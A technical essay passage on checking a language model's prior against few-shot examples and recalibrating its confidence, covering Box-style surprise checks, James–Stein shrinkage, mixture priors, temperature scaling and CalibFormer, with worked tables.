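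Widening the prior causes a problem when the aim is to compare hypotheses. Abdelrazeq, Al-Labadi and Alzaatreh (2019) warn in *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* that it biases the analysis. They measure the evidence for a value by dividing its posterior density by its prior density, so a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. With the prior N(0, 1) and a measurement of 3 with standard deviation 1, the ratio for θ = 0 is 0.15. If the prior's standard deviation is 100, the ratio is 1.11, which counts as weak evidence in favour of 0 even though the measurement is three standard deviations away. This happens because the wide prior puts most of its probability on values that fit the measurement even worse than 0 does. A vague prior is therefore safer for estimating a quantity than for choosing between candidate tasks.

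A prompt-writer uses the same examples twice by rewording a prompt until the model predicts them well, then citing those predictions as evidence that the model's confidence is sound. Checking the confidence on new labelled examples avoids this problem.

### Carrying the check over to a prompt

A language model's prior over tasks isn't available for inspection, but the model does make forecasts, and Box's check needs only forecasts. By the chain rule of probability, the prior predictive probability of a list of labels is a product:

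p(y₁, …, yₖ | inputs) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

where each term also depends on the inputs up to that point. The model can supply every term. The following procedure is an inference from the statistics, not a method that Box or the other statisticians above tested on language models:

1. Give the model the first example's input with no examples before it, and record the rescaled probability of each label.
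2. Add the first example's correct label to the prompt, give the second input, and record the probabilities again. Continue through all k examples.
3. For each example, calculate the surprise, −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
4. Calculate the expected surprise, which is the average of −log₂ p over the possible labels, weighted by the model's own probabilities.
5. Add up both columns and work out how often a total surprise this large would occur if the model's probabilities were right.

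Suppose a model labels four film reviews and gives these probabilities to the correct labels:

| Example | Probability of correct label | Surprise (bits) | Expected surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| Total | | 6.38 | 3.57 |

For the last three reviews, the model gave the wrong label the higher probability. The correct sequence of labels has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.012. Only the sequence with the first label reversed is equally improbable, and none is less probable. So p = 0.012 + 0.012 = 0.024, and the labels are surprising at the 5% level.

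This p-value treats the four forecasts as fixed. A stricter version would draw each label from the model's own probabilities and add it to the prompt before moving to the next input. Repeating the whole sequence many times would show how much total surprise the model's forecasts imply when they can change in response to earlier labels. This would take many more runs of the model.

Prior expansions suggest a version aimed at overconfidence. Mix each forecast with a small share γ of a uniform forecast over C labels, and take the derivative of the log probability at γ = 0. Each example then contributes

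1 / (C × p) − 1

where p is the probability of the correct label. The expected contribution is zero if the model's probabilities are right. In the table above, the total is 2.4, so less confident forecasts would have fitted the labels better.

The check scores only the labels, not the text of the reviews. Evans and Moshonov give a reason for this when the inputs carry no information about the labelling rule. They argue that a check on the prior should hold fixed any aspect of the data whose distribution doesn't depend on the parameter, because a surprising value there suggests a problem with the data model, not the prior. But in Lin and Lee's model of in-context learning, the inputs help to identify the task, so scoring only the labels ignores some of the evidence about conflict between the prior and the data.

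### How many examples the check needs

A simpler version of this check counts misses, the examples where the model's top label was wrong. It works even if a company withholds token probabilities, as long as the model's answers include a confidence level. If every answer has 90% confidence and that confidence is accurate, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution with a 10% chance of a miss on each example.

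Suppose the model is really right only 60% of the time, independently on each example. A test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would perform as follows:

| Examples | Misses needed to reject | False-alarm rate | Chance of detecting the overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0% | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 35% |
| 4 | 3 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 8 | 3 | 3.8% | 68% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 95% |

With one example, the test can never reject, because a single miss has a 10% chance even if the confidence is right. The detection rate drops from three examples to four because two misses in four would happen 5.2% of the time by chance, just over the limit, so the test requires three misses. A user who accepted 5.2% would detect the problem 52% of the time. The surprise version can make better use of forecasts that vary in confidence, but no scoring rule can get much information from four labels.

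An error of 30 percentage points is also unusually large. If the model's true accuracy were 80%, the gap would be close to the average overconfidence that Michael and colleagues found, and a test with 20 examples would detect it only 37% of the time. With 100 examples and a threshold of 16 misses, the chance would be 87%. A developer with that many labelled cases can measure the few-shot prompt's calibration directly by drawing many sets of examples and testing each on fresh cases.

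A check for conflict between the prior and the data may miss underconfidence. In the third section, the forecaster that allowed for unrelated labels was underconfident by 40 percentage points after one correctly labelled review, but the label didn't conflict with its prior, so the check would not detect this. If LLaMA-30B's underconfidence on film reviews arose the same way, the check would have missed it too.

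A forecast can also pass the check without being useful. A model that gives each of two labels a 50% probability, whatever the input, always passes because its actual surprise always equals its expected surprise.

### What does not carry over

A statistician who finds a conflict can look at the prior, see which values it ruled out and try another, but a prompt-writer has only a list of surprising labels. The examples may contradict the model's prior, but they may also contain mistakes, be confusingly formatted or be unrepresentative. Evans and Moshonov handled this problem by checking the data model first, using the details of the data that a sufficient statistic leaves out. A prompt-writer can't do the same for film reviews and a language model, because nobody has written down a data model from which to derive such a statistic.

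The p-value can also depend on the order of the examples. If a forecaster treats examples as exchangeable, the chain rule gives their labels the same joint probability in any order. A language model, however, might give two labels a joint probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in one order and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the other, so the p-value would depend partly on an arbitrary choice. Averaging the joint probability over all possible orders would remove this dependence, and averaging over a random sample of orders would reduce it. Running the check in five orders and reporting the smallest p-value would be a mistake, because it could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 25%.

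Nor can the check distinguish a bad prior from bad updating. Take two forecasters that have each seen one positive label:

- One has a Beta(7, 1) prior and counts the label once, so its next forecast is (7 + 1) / (8 + 1) = 8/9.
- The other has a Beta(1, 1) prior but counts the label seven times, so its next forecast is (1 + 7) / (2 + 7) = 8/9.

If the next label is negative, both forecasts are equally wrong, although one forecaster has a faulty prior and the other updates badly. Two further tests can distinguish them. Before any labels, the forecaster with the faulty prior gives 7/8 and the other gives 1/2. If the first label is changed to negative, their forecasts become 7/9 and 1/9. A prompt-writer can run the same tests by recording the model's zero-shot forecast, then reversing a label to see how far the forecast moves. The zero-shot forecast is the cleanest evidence about the prior because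 the model has not updated on any examples, though the prompt's wording still affects it.

Finally, when a prompt contains four examples, the check scores forecasts made from zero, one, two and three of them, but the user relies on a forecast made from all four. LLaMA's calibration error often changed sharply over that range. A model could fail the check because its zero-shot forecasts were poor and still be well calibrated with four examples, or it could pass and then become overconfident with all four.

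With so few examples, a failed check is a reason to examine the labels, the format and the zero-shot forecast, but passing the check is only weak reassurance. Statisticians can also choose priors that have less influence when data contradict them. Some recalibration methods adjust a model's confidence using its errors on its own examples, without first deciding whether there is a conflict.

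## Shrinkage and the recalibration of few-shot confidence

A handful of examples gives a noisy estimate of how often a model is right. Shrinkage reduces the noise by pulling the estimate towards a value based on more data, such as the model's average accuracy on other tasks. This improves estimates on average but makes them worse for tasks unlike the others, so shrinkage works best with a check for conflict between that value and the task's own examples. Existing recalibration methods for few-shot prompts differ mainly in how much they rely on the labels in the prompt.

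### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose there are n unknown quantities, and someone measures each of them once with noise of variance σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement zᵢ. In 1961 James and Stein showed that if n is at least three, another set of estimates has a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are:

estimate of quantity i = (1 − (n − 2)σ² / Σⱼ zⱼ²) × zᵢ

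The multiplier in brackets is below 1, so it pulls every measurement towards zero. Another version pulls the measurements towards their average. It applies the multiplier to each measurement's distance from the average, uses those distances in the sum of squares, and replaces n − 2 with n − 3.

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, tried this on baseball. They took the batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) of 18 players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and predicted the averages for the rest of the season. A simplified version of the calculation is:

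1. The 18 early averages have a mean of 0.265. Chance alone gives an average over 45 at-bats a variance of 0.265 × 0.735 / 45 = 0.00433.
2. The squared distances of the early averages from 0.265 add up to 0.0824.
3. The multiplier is 1 − 15 × 0.00433 / 0.0824 = 0.21, so each player keeps about a fifth of his early lead or deficit.

For five of the players, this gives:

| Early average | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
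|---|---|---|
| 0.400 | 0.294 | 0.346 |
| 0.378 | 0.289 | 0.298 |
| 0.356 | 0.285 | 0.276 |
| 0.333 | 0.280 | 0.222 |
| 0.222 | 0.256 | 0.226 |

Over all 18 players, shrinking cuts the total squared error from 0.075 to 0.021. Efron and Morris report that their rules at least halved the mean squared error in this and two other applications. But shrinking made the estimate for the last player in the table worse, since his early average was only 0.004 away from his later one.

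The total error falls because shrinking the measurements slightly reduces the error from noise by more than it adds error from bias. Multiplying every measurement by c gives an expected total error of c²nσ² + (1 − c)²Σμᵢ², where μᵢ is the true value of quantity i. Just below c = 1, the noise term falls in proportion to 1 − c, while the bias term grows with its square. For a single quantity, the expected error is c²σ² + (1 − c)²μᵢ², which exceeds the unshrunk error σ² when μᵢ is further from the centre than σ√((1 + c)/(1 − c)). In the baseball case that distance is 0.082, so shrinking should worsen the estimates for players whose true average is above 0.347. The player who started at 0.400 hit 0.346 afterwards, close to that threshold, and his shrunk and unshrunk estimates were about equally wrong.

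Bayes' rule leads to nearly the same formula. If the true values come from a bell curve with mean m and variance τ², the posterior mean for measurement zᵢ is

m + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (zᵢ − m)

An ordinary Bayesian has to supply m and τ² in advance. Empirical Bayes, the framework Efron and Morris use to present the estimator, estimates them from the whole group of measurements. When the measurements vary little more than they would by chance, as the early batting averages did, the estimate of τ² is small and the pull is strong.

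### Shrinking the accuracy of one prompt

A developer who has tested a model on many earlier tasks can use those results to help estimate its accuracy with a new prompt. Suppose the model's accuracy on those tasks averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. A Beta(16, 4) prior matches these figures. The new prompt has eight examples, and the model predicts five of their labels correctly when shown each example without its label. The accuracy on these examples alone is 5/8 = 0.625. Combining them with the prior gives a shrunk estimate of (16 + 5) / (20 + 8) = 0.75.

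If the new task really comes from the same population as the earlier ones, the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate, in percentage points, is:

| Examples | Own record only | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 23 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 14 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.7 |

A developer who ignored the examples and always answered 80%, the pooled average, would have a typical error of 8.7 points. Matching that error using only the prompt's own examples takes 20 of them. Combining three examples with the pooled average reduces the error by only 0.6 points, so nearly all of the information in a low-shot estimate comes from other tasks.

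The estimate describes average accuracy, but a user wants a confidence for each answer. One solution is to shift all of the model's confidences until their mean is 0.75, which keeps their ranking. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study the more general problem of learning, for each of many yes-or-no questions, a curve that converts a model's stated probability into the true frequency. For 300 questions with 16 labels each, they roughly estimate the squared error, ignoring constant factors. Learning each curve from its own question's labels gives an error of about 0.16. Pooling the labels from all the questions gives an error of about 0.0035 for the shape the curves share, and each question's offset from that shape adds at most about 0.06. After pooling, most of the remaining error therefore comes from differences between the questions.

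Li and Yang also prove that it is better to choose the size of the corrections once, using held-out labels from all the questions. Tuning the size separately for each question, using only that question's labels, can multiply the error by a factor that grows with the number of questions.

Pooling can't always determine how far to shrink. Suppose a developer has one label for each of many questions, and half of the labels are positive. Every question might have a 50% rate of positive labels, so one positive label should leave the forecast at 0.5. Or half of the questions might always have positive labels and the other half never, so one positive label should raise the forecast to 1. With only one label per question, the developer can't distinguish these cases, however many questions there are. The best compromise after a positive label is a forecast of 0.75, which adds 1/16 to the unavoidable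 squared error in either case. Li and Yang prove that with n labels per question and enough questions, this excess error is at most 1/2ⁿ, or about 0.004 with eight labels.

### Priors that give way to the data

If the model had predicted only one of the eight labels correctly, the shrunk estimate would still be 17/28 = 0.61. But under Beta(16, 4), the probability of a result that poor is only about 0.001. More likely, this task is unlike the earlier ones, so the pooled average should have little influence on its estimate. Shrinkage therefore needs a check for conflict between the prior and the new data. If the check finds a conflict, the developer must still decide how much to weaken the prior.

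A mixture prior makes that decision automatically. It gives most of its weight to an informative prior and the rest to a vague one, and Bayes' rule then moves weight to whichever predicted the data better. Take the previous section's N(0, 1) prior with weight 0.9, and add N(0, 100) with weight 0.1. If a measurement with noise of variance 1 comes out at 3:

1. The informative part predicted the measurement with distribution N(0, 2), which has a density of 0.0297 at 3. The vague part predicted it with N(0, 101), which has a density of 0.0380.
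2. Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.0268 and 0.0038.
3. Dividing by their sum gives the vague part a posterior weight of 0.12.

The same steps for other measurements give:

| Measurement | Weight of vague part | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Mean with N(0, 1) alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1.68 | 0.89 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 2.86 | 1.29 | 2 |
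| 5 | 0.88 | 4.65 | 1.26 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 9.90 | 1.00 | 5 |

The mixture becomes less certain as the prior and the measurement move apart, whereas N(0, 1) alone always gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. The mixture is least certain where its two parts have similar weights. It responds more slowly than Box's check, which gave p = 0.034 for a measurement of 3, because the vague part spreads its probability so widely that it predicts a 3 only 1.3 times as well as the informative part.

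*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes that empirical Bayes theory blurs the distinction between estimation and testing. A mixture prior does so too, because the weight of the vague part is both a measure of conflict and an ingredient of the estimate. For the accuracy of a prompt, the developer could mix Beta(16, 4), with weight 0.9, and the vague Beta(1, 1), with weight 0.1:

| Examples predicted correctly | Own record | Beta(16, 4) alone | Weight of vague part | Mixture |
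|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| 0 of 3 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The mixture barely changes the estimate for an ordinary prompt, but after one success in eight it gives the pooled average little weight. Even three examples can move the estimate a long way if the model gets all of them wrong. How far it moves in that case depends heavily on the weight chosen for the vague part of the mixture. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, three misses out of three would give an estimate of 0.61. The weight should reflect how often new tasks are unlike the old ones, which the developer can estimate only after testing many tasks. Penn gives the vague part a weight of 0.2 in an example for clinical trials.

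A heavy-tailed prior gradually loses influence as a measurement moves far from the prior's centre, even without a separate vague component. When a measurement with unit noise lies far from the centre, the prior pulls the estimate back by roughly the slope of its log density there. This slope keeps growing with distance for a normal prior. A standard Cauchy prior has much more of its probability far from the centre, and its slope at distance θ is 2θ / (1 + θ²), which shrinks beyond θ = 1. After a measurement of 10, the Cauchy prior gives an estimate of about 9.8, compared with 5 for N(0, 1).

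A power prior raises the likelihood of earlier data to a power δ between 0 and 1, which gives those data less weight. If Beta(16, 4) came from 20 earlier answers, setting δ = 0.25 would count them as five and give Beta(4, 1). The estimate would be 0.69 after five successes in eight new answers and 0.38 after one success in eight. A fixed δ weakens the pull of the earlier data by the same amount whether or not they conflict with the new data, so it makes the shrinkage milder but does not detect conflict. Penn's software can set δ to reach a target strength of evidence. In one example it set δ to 0.05, so each historical patient counted as a twentieth of a new one.

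### Temperature scaling and scaling-binning

Temperature scaling is the standard way to recalibrate a classifier. It divides the log odds between labels by a number T, the temperature, and converts the results back to probabilities. For example, with two labels, a confidence of 0.95 has log odds of 2.94. Setting T = 2 reduces the log odds to 1.47, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.81. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The most probable label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. A developer chooses the T that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels in a set of labelled cases.

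Scaling-binning goes further:

1. Fit a scaling function to labelled cases, as in temperature scaling.
2. Sort the scaled probabilities into bins (ten by default) with equal numbers of cases.
3. Replace each probability with the average scaled probability in its bin.

Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on LLaMA-2-7B, using each task's training set for the labelled cases. They fitted the correction to zero-shot predictions, to predictions with the same number of examples as the test, or to predictions from one fixed prompt that they then also used in the test. ECE for the last two versions was:

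| Task | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature, same number | Temperature, fixed prompt | Scaling-binning, same number | Scaling-binning, fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 0.223 | 0.197 | 0.176 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| SST-2 | 8 | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| CB | 1 | 0.316 | 0.357 | 0.217 | 0.109 | 0.088 |
| CB | 8 | 0.210 | 0.216 | 0.210 | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| RTE | 1 | 0.110 | 0.115 | 0.082 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
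| RTE | 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.117 |
| AGNews | 1 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
| AGNews | 8 | 0.123 | 0.082 | 0.080 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Temperature scaling mostly failed. With one example, a temperature fitted for that number of examples made ECE worse on three of the four tasks. Fitting a temperature to the exact prompt worked better but still left an ECE of 0.176 on SST-2. Label bias, which makes a model overconfident in some labels and underconfident in others, may be part of the reason. A single temperature raises or lowers all the confidences together, so it can't correct both errors.

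Scaling-binning did much better on SST-2 and AGNews, but it did less well on CB and hardly helped on RTE with eight examples. Zhang and colleagues say it brings calibration error below 0.1, but it doesn't do so in every setting. The improvement must come from the scaling function, because the binning step only rounds the scaled probabilities to ten values and leaves their average unchanged. The function must have fitted better than a temperature did, perhaps because it could also shift the probabilities up or down.

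The lowest values are also somewhat suspect. On 300 test items with an accuracy of 95%, even a perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every answer the same confidence would have an average ECE of about 0.01. Scores of 0.004 to 0.009 would need either a larger test set than the earlier SST-2 and AGNews accuracies suggest or a correction that had already used the test labels. The uncorrected errors also differ from the main results for the same model. With eight examples on AGNews, the ECE is 0.123 here but 0.053 in the main results.

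Zhang and colleagues don't say how many labelled cases the corrections used. *Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) gives a rough minimum for Platt scaling, which fits a multiplier and a shift to the log odds. The researchers moved emotion classifiers to new datasets. On one dataset, about 50 randomly chosen labels gave a result close to that from all the available labels. On another, where most emotions are rare, 25 were enough if they included both positive and negative cases, but random samples had to be larger because small ones often had no positives. On a third, more labels made little difference. When a sample contained only one class, the researchers left the classifier uncorrected.

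An easier option for a developer with 50 spare labeled examples is to put some of them in the prompt. Going from one example to eight lowered LLaMA-2-7B's uncorrected ECE on SST-2 from 0.223 to 0.049, far more than temperature scaling did with one example.

### Fitting a temperature to the prompt's own examples

The prompt's own examples can replace the separate labels. Dhar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. In one, the model predicts each example's label from the examples before it. In the other, it predicts each label from about half of the other examples, chosen at random. Each method then fits one temperature to the k predictions.

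This estimate has no shrinkage, so it can be extreme when there are few examples. Suppose there are three examples, and the model gives each correct label a probability of 0.6. Lowering the temperature always makes the correct labels more probable, so the best temperature is the lowest the search allows. At 0.01, the lower limit in these tests, a confidence of 0.6 becomes practically 1. This would happen often, because a model with 90% accuracy gets all three examples right 73% of the time, and would get all eight right 43% of the time if there were eight. A developer could avoid it by shrinking each prompt's temperature towards a pooled value from earlier tasks.

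With more examples, the method worked better than Zhang and colleagues' results would suggest. For Phi-4-mini with random examples, each version reduced average ECE from 25.7% to 9.1%. The newer models were mostly overconfident, which a single temperature can correct, and here each prompt had its own temperature.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples, temperatures fitted by predicting each label from the earlier ones reduced ECE from 12.2% to 8.2% but worsened the Brier score from 0.246 to 0.261. For Qwen3.5-9B, ECE fell from 10.2% to 7.3%, but the Brier score rose from 0.308 to 0.321. This is probably because fitting a separate noisy temperature for each prompt makes confidence vary for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. These errors partly cancel in ECE when averaged over many prompts, but each one affects the Brier score.

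### Self-ensembling

Li and colleagues reduced noise by asking the same model several times and combining its answers. They changed the three examples in the prompt, the wording of the instructions, or both, and compared three ways of combining the predictions. Suppose one prompt gives Positive a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3:

- **Mean probability** averages the two, for a confidence of 0.6 in Positive.
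- **Max probability** takes the highest probability each label received, 0.9 for Positive and 0.7 for Negative, and rescales them to sum to one. Confidence in Positive is 0.56.
- **Majority vote** adds up the probabilities of the winning labels, 0.9 for Positive and 0.7 for Negative, and picks Positive. It then averages only the prompts that agreed with this choice, so confidence stays at 0.9.

On a hate-speech task, varying both the examples and the wording of the prompt, then taking the maximum, reduced Flan-T5-large's ECE from 0.271 to 0.160, while F1 barely changed, from 40.1 to 39.7. On party manifestos, ECE fell from 0.476 to 0.193, but F1 also fell, from 13.0 to 11.2. Taking the mean instead gave an ECE of 0.237 on hate speech and 0.354 on manifestos, and majority vote gave a slightly higher ECE than a single prompt. Across learning methods, including ones that retrain the model, ECE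 fell by an average of 43%. These tests left out SST-2 and RTE, so the impossible ECE values for those tasks don't affect this average.

Averaging is a form of shrinkage, since it pulls each prompt's forecast towards the forecast of the group. Taking the maximum can lower confidence further, even when the prompts agree. If two prompts give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for Positive, it gives a confidence of 0.82, lower than their mean of 0.85. This suits an overconfident model, but it would have made LLaMA-30B's underconfidence on film reviews worse. The method doesn't use information about whether the model was right, so it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

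Self-ensembling needs no labels for tuning, which Li and colleagues present as its advantage over temperature scaling. But varying the examples requires either more labelled cases than fit in one prompt or reusing the same ones. Reusing them in different orders helps only moderately. When Dhar and colleagues averaged Phi-4-mini's predictions over five orders, which took five runs of the model, ECE fell from 25.7% to 21.4%.

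### CalibFormer

Dhar and colleagues' own method, CalibFormer, learns from other tasks how a model's record on a prompt's examples relates to its accuracy on the next case. It works as follows:

1. The language model predicts the label of each example from the examples before it, and finally the label of the test case.
2. For each position, CalibFormer receives five numbers. Two are the probabilities of the model's most probable and second most probable labels. The other three describe the previous position, namely whether the model's answer was right, what probability it gave to the correct label, and the square of one minus that probability.
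3. A small transformer with 0.61 million weights reads the whole sequence and estimates the probability that the model's answer to the test case is right. That is the new confidence.
4. If the user wants probabilities for all the labels, the method finds the temperature that gives the top label this confidence.

For a prompt with two examples, in which the model gets the first wrong and the second right, the input might be:

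| Position | Top label | Second label | Previous answer right | Probability of previous correct label | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Example 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Test case | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The last three numbers in the first row are placeholders, because nothing precedes the first example. None of the inputs depends on the task's subject or on the number of labels, so one trained calibrator can be used for any classification task.

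Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on predictions that three open-weight models with 8 to 20 billion weights made on ten tasks, in prompts with 20 examples. They scored it only on predictions made after at least five examples. When earlier predictions were also scored, it memorised what to expect of the training tasks instead of using the record in the prompt. They also varied the training data in two ways. They flattened the language models' probabilities to produce less confident cases, and they replaced the correct labels with random draws from a flattened version of the models' forecasts to produce cases that ranged from nearly calibrated to severely overconfident.

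The tests used eight new tasks and four new models, with four of the tasks for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average ECE, in percent, was:

| Model | Examples | Uncorrected | Temperature, from earlier examples | Temperature, from half the examples | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Random | 25.7 | 9.1 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Similar | 18.3 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Random | 20.9 | 7.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
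| Gemma-4-E4B | Similar | 18.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Random | 10.2 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Similar | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Random | 12.2 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Similar | 10.2 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

CalibFormer also improved the average Brier score for every model, including the two for which temperature scaling made it worse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash with random examples, the score fell from 0.246 to 0.223.

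The calibrator's design accounts for little of this. A version given only the confidence and the record of right and wrong answers had an average ECE of 5.5% over the three open-weight models, compared with 5.4% for the full version. Even logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 5.7% when trained on summaries of the same data. Isotonic calibration, a flexible curve-fitting method that Dhar and colleagues describe as needing more samples than temperature scaling, did worse, at 11.1%. Training on other tasks seems to matter most, and it is also what makes shrinkage effective.

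CalibFormer can make a well-calibrated model's calibration slightly worse. For Qwen3.5-9B on product reviews that describe hypothetical situations (Amazon Counterfactual), ECE rose from 4.9% to 5.4% with random examples and from 4.3% to 6.3% with similar ones. On medical exam questions with similar examples, it rose from 4.4% to 5.6%. A temperature method also sometimes did better than CalibFormer. For Phi-4-mini on When2Call with random examples, ECE was 11.4% with the better temperature method and 13.1% with CalibFormer, both far below the uncorrected 36.4%.

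The method needs the model's probabilities for the examples in the prompt. With open-weight models, a single pass over the prompt can provide these when the labels have different first tokens. With a commercial model that returns probabilities only for its answer, a prompt with k examples requires k additional requests.

### What remains possible with fewer than five examples

The methods use different evidence, so they run out of it at different points:

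| Method | Shrinks towards | Response to conflict | With fewer than five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled accuracy, single Beta prior | Accuracy on earlier tasks | None | Works, but stays close to the pooled average |
| Pooled accuracy, mixture prior | Accuracy on earlier tasks, unless the examples disagree strongly | Moves weight to the vague part | Reacts only if nearly every prediction is wrong |
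| Power prior with fixed δ | Accuracy on earlier tasks, more weakly | None | Works, with more noise than the full prior |
| Temperature or scaling-binning, separate labels | Nothing | None | Works if there are dozens of other labelled cases |
| Temperature, prompt's own examples | Nothing | Lowers confidence after confident mistakes | Often goes to an extreme |
| Self-ensembling | The average over several prompts (mean rule) | Shows disagreement between prompts, not with the labels | Works by rewording or reordering |
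| CalibFormer | Patterns learned from other tasks | Lowers confidence after confident mistakes | Untrained for this range |

CalibFormer comes closest to combining shrinkage with a conflict check. It adjusts confidence directly, using the probability that the model gave to each correct label, the same quantity that the previous section's check converts into surprise. It doesn't identify whether the prior, the labels or the format caused the mistakes. Because its training included artificially flattened predictions, it could also raise confidence that is too low, an error the check may miss.

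Its results with very few examples are hard to judge. For prompts with three to ten examples, it reduced average ECE over the three open-weight models from 19.0% to 6.0%. That average doesn't separate prompts with three or four examples from longer ones, and Dhar and colleagues scored the method in training only on the longer ones. The tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash began at five examples.

A prompt with a single example contains almost no evidence about how well calibrated the model's confidence is on that prompt, so any correction has to come from other prompts. A developer could collect one-shot prompts from many earlier tasks, measure how far confidence was from accuracy on each, and apply the average correction to the next one. If the model's confidence was wrong in opposite directions on earlier tasks, as LLaMA-30B's was on film reviews and Commonsense QA, the average correction would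 not fix the error on either.
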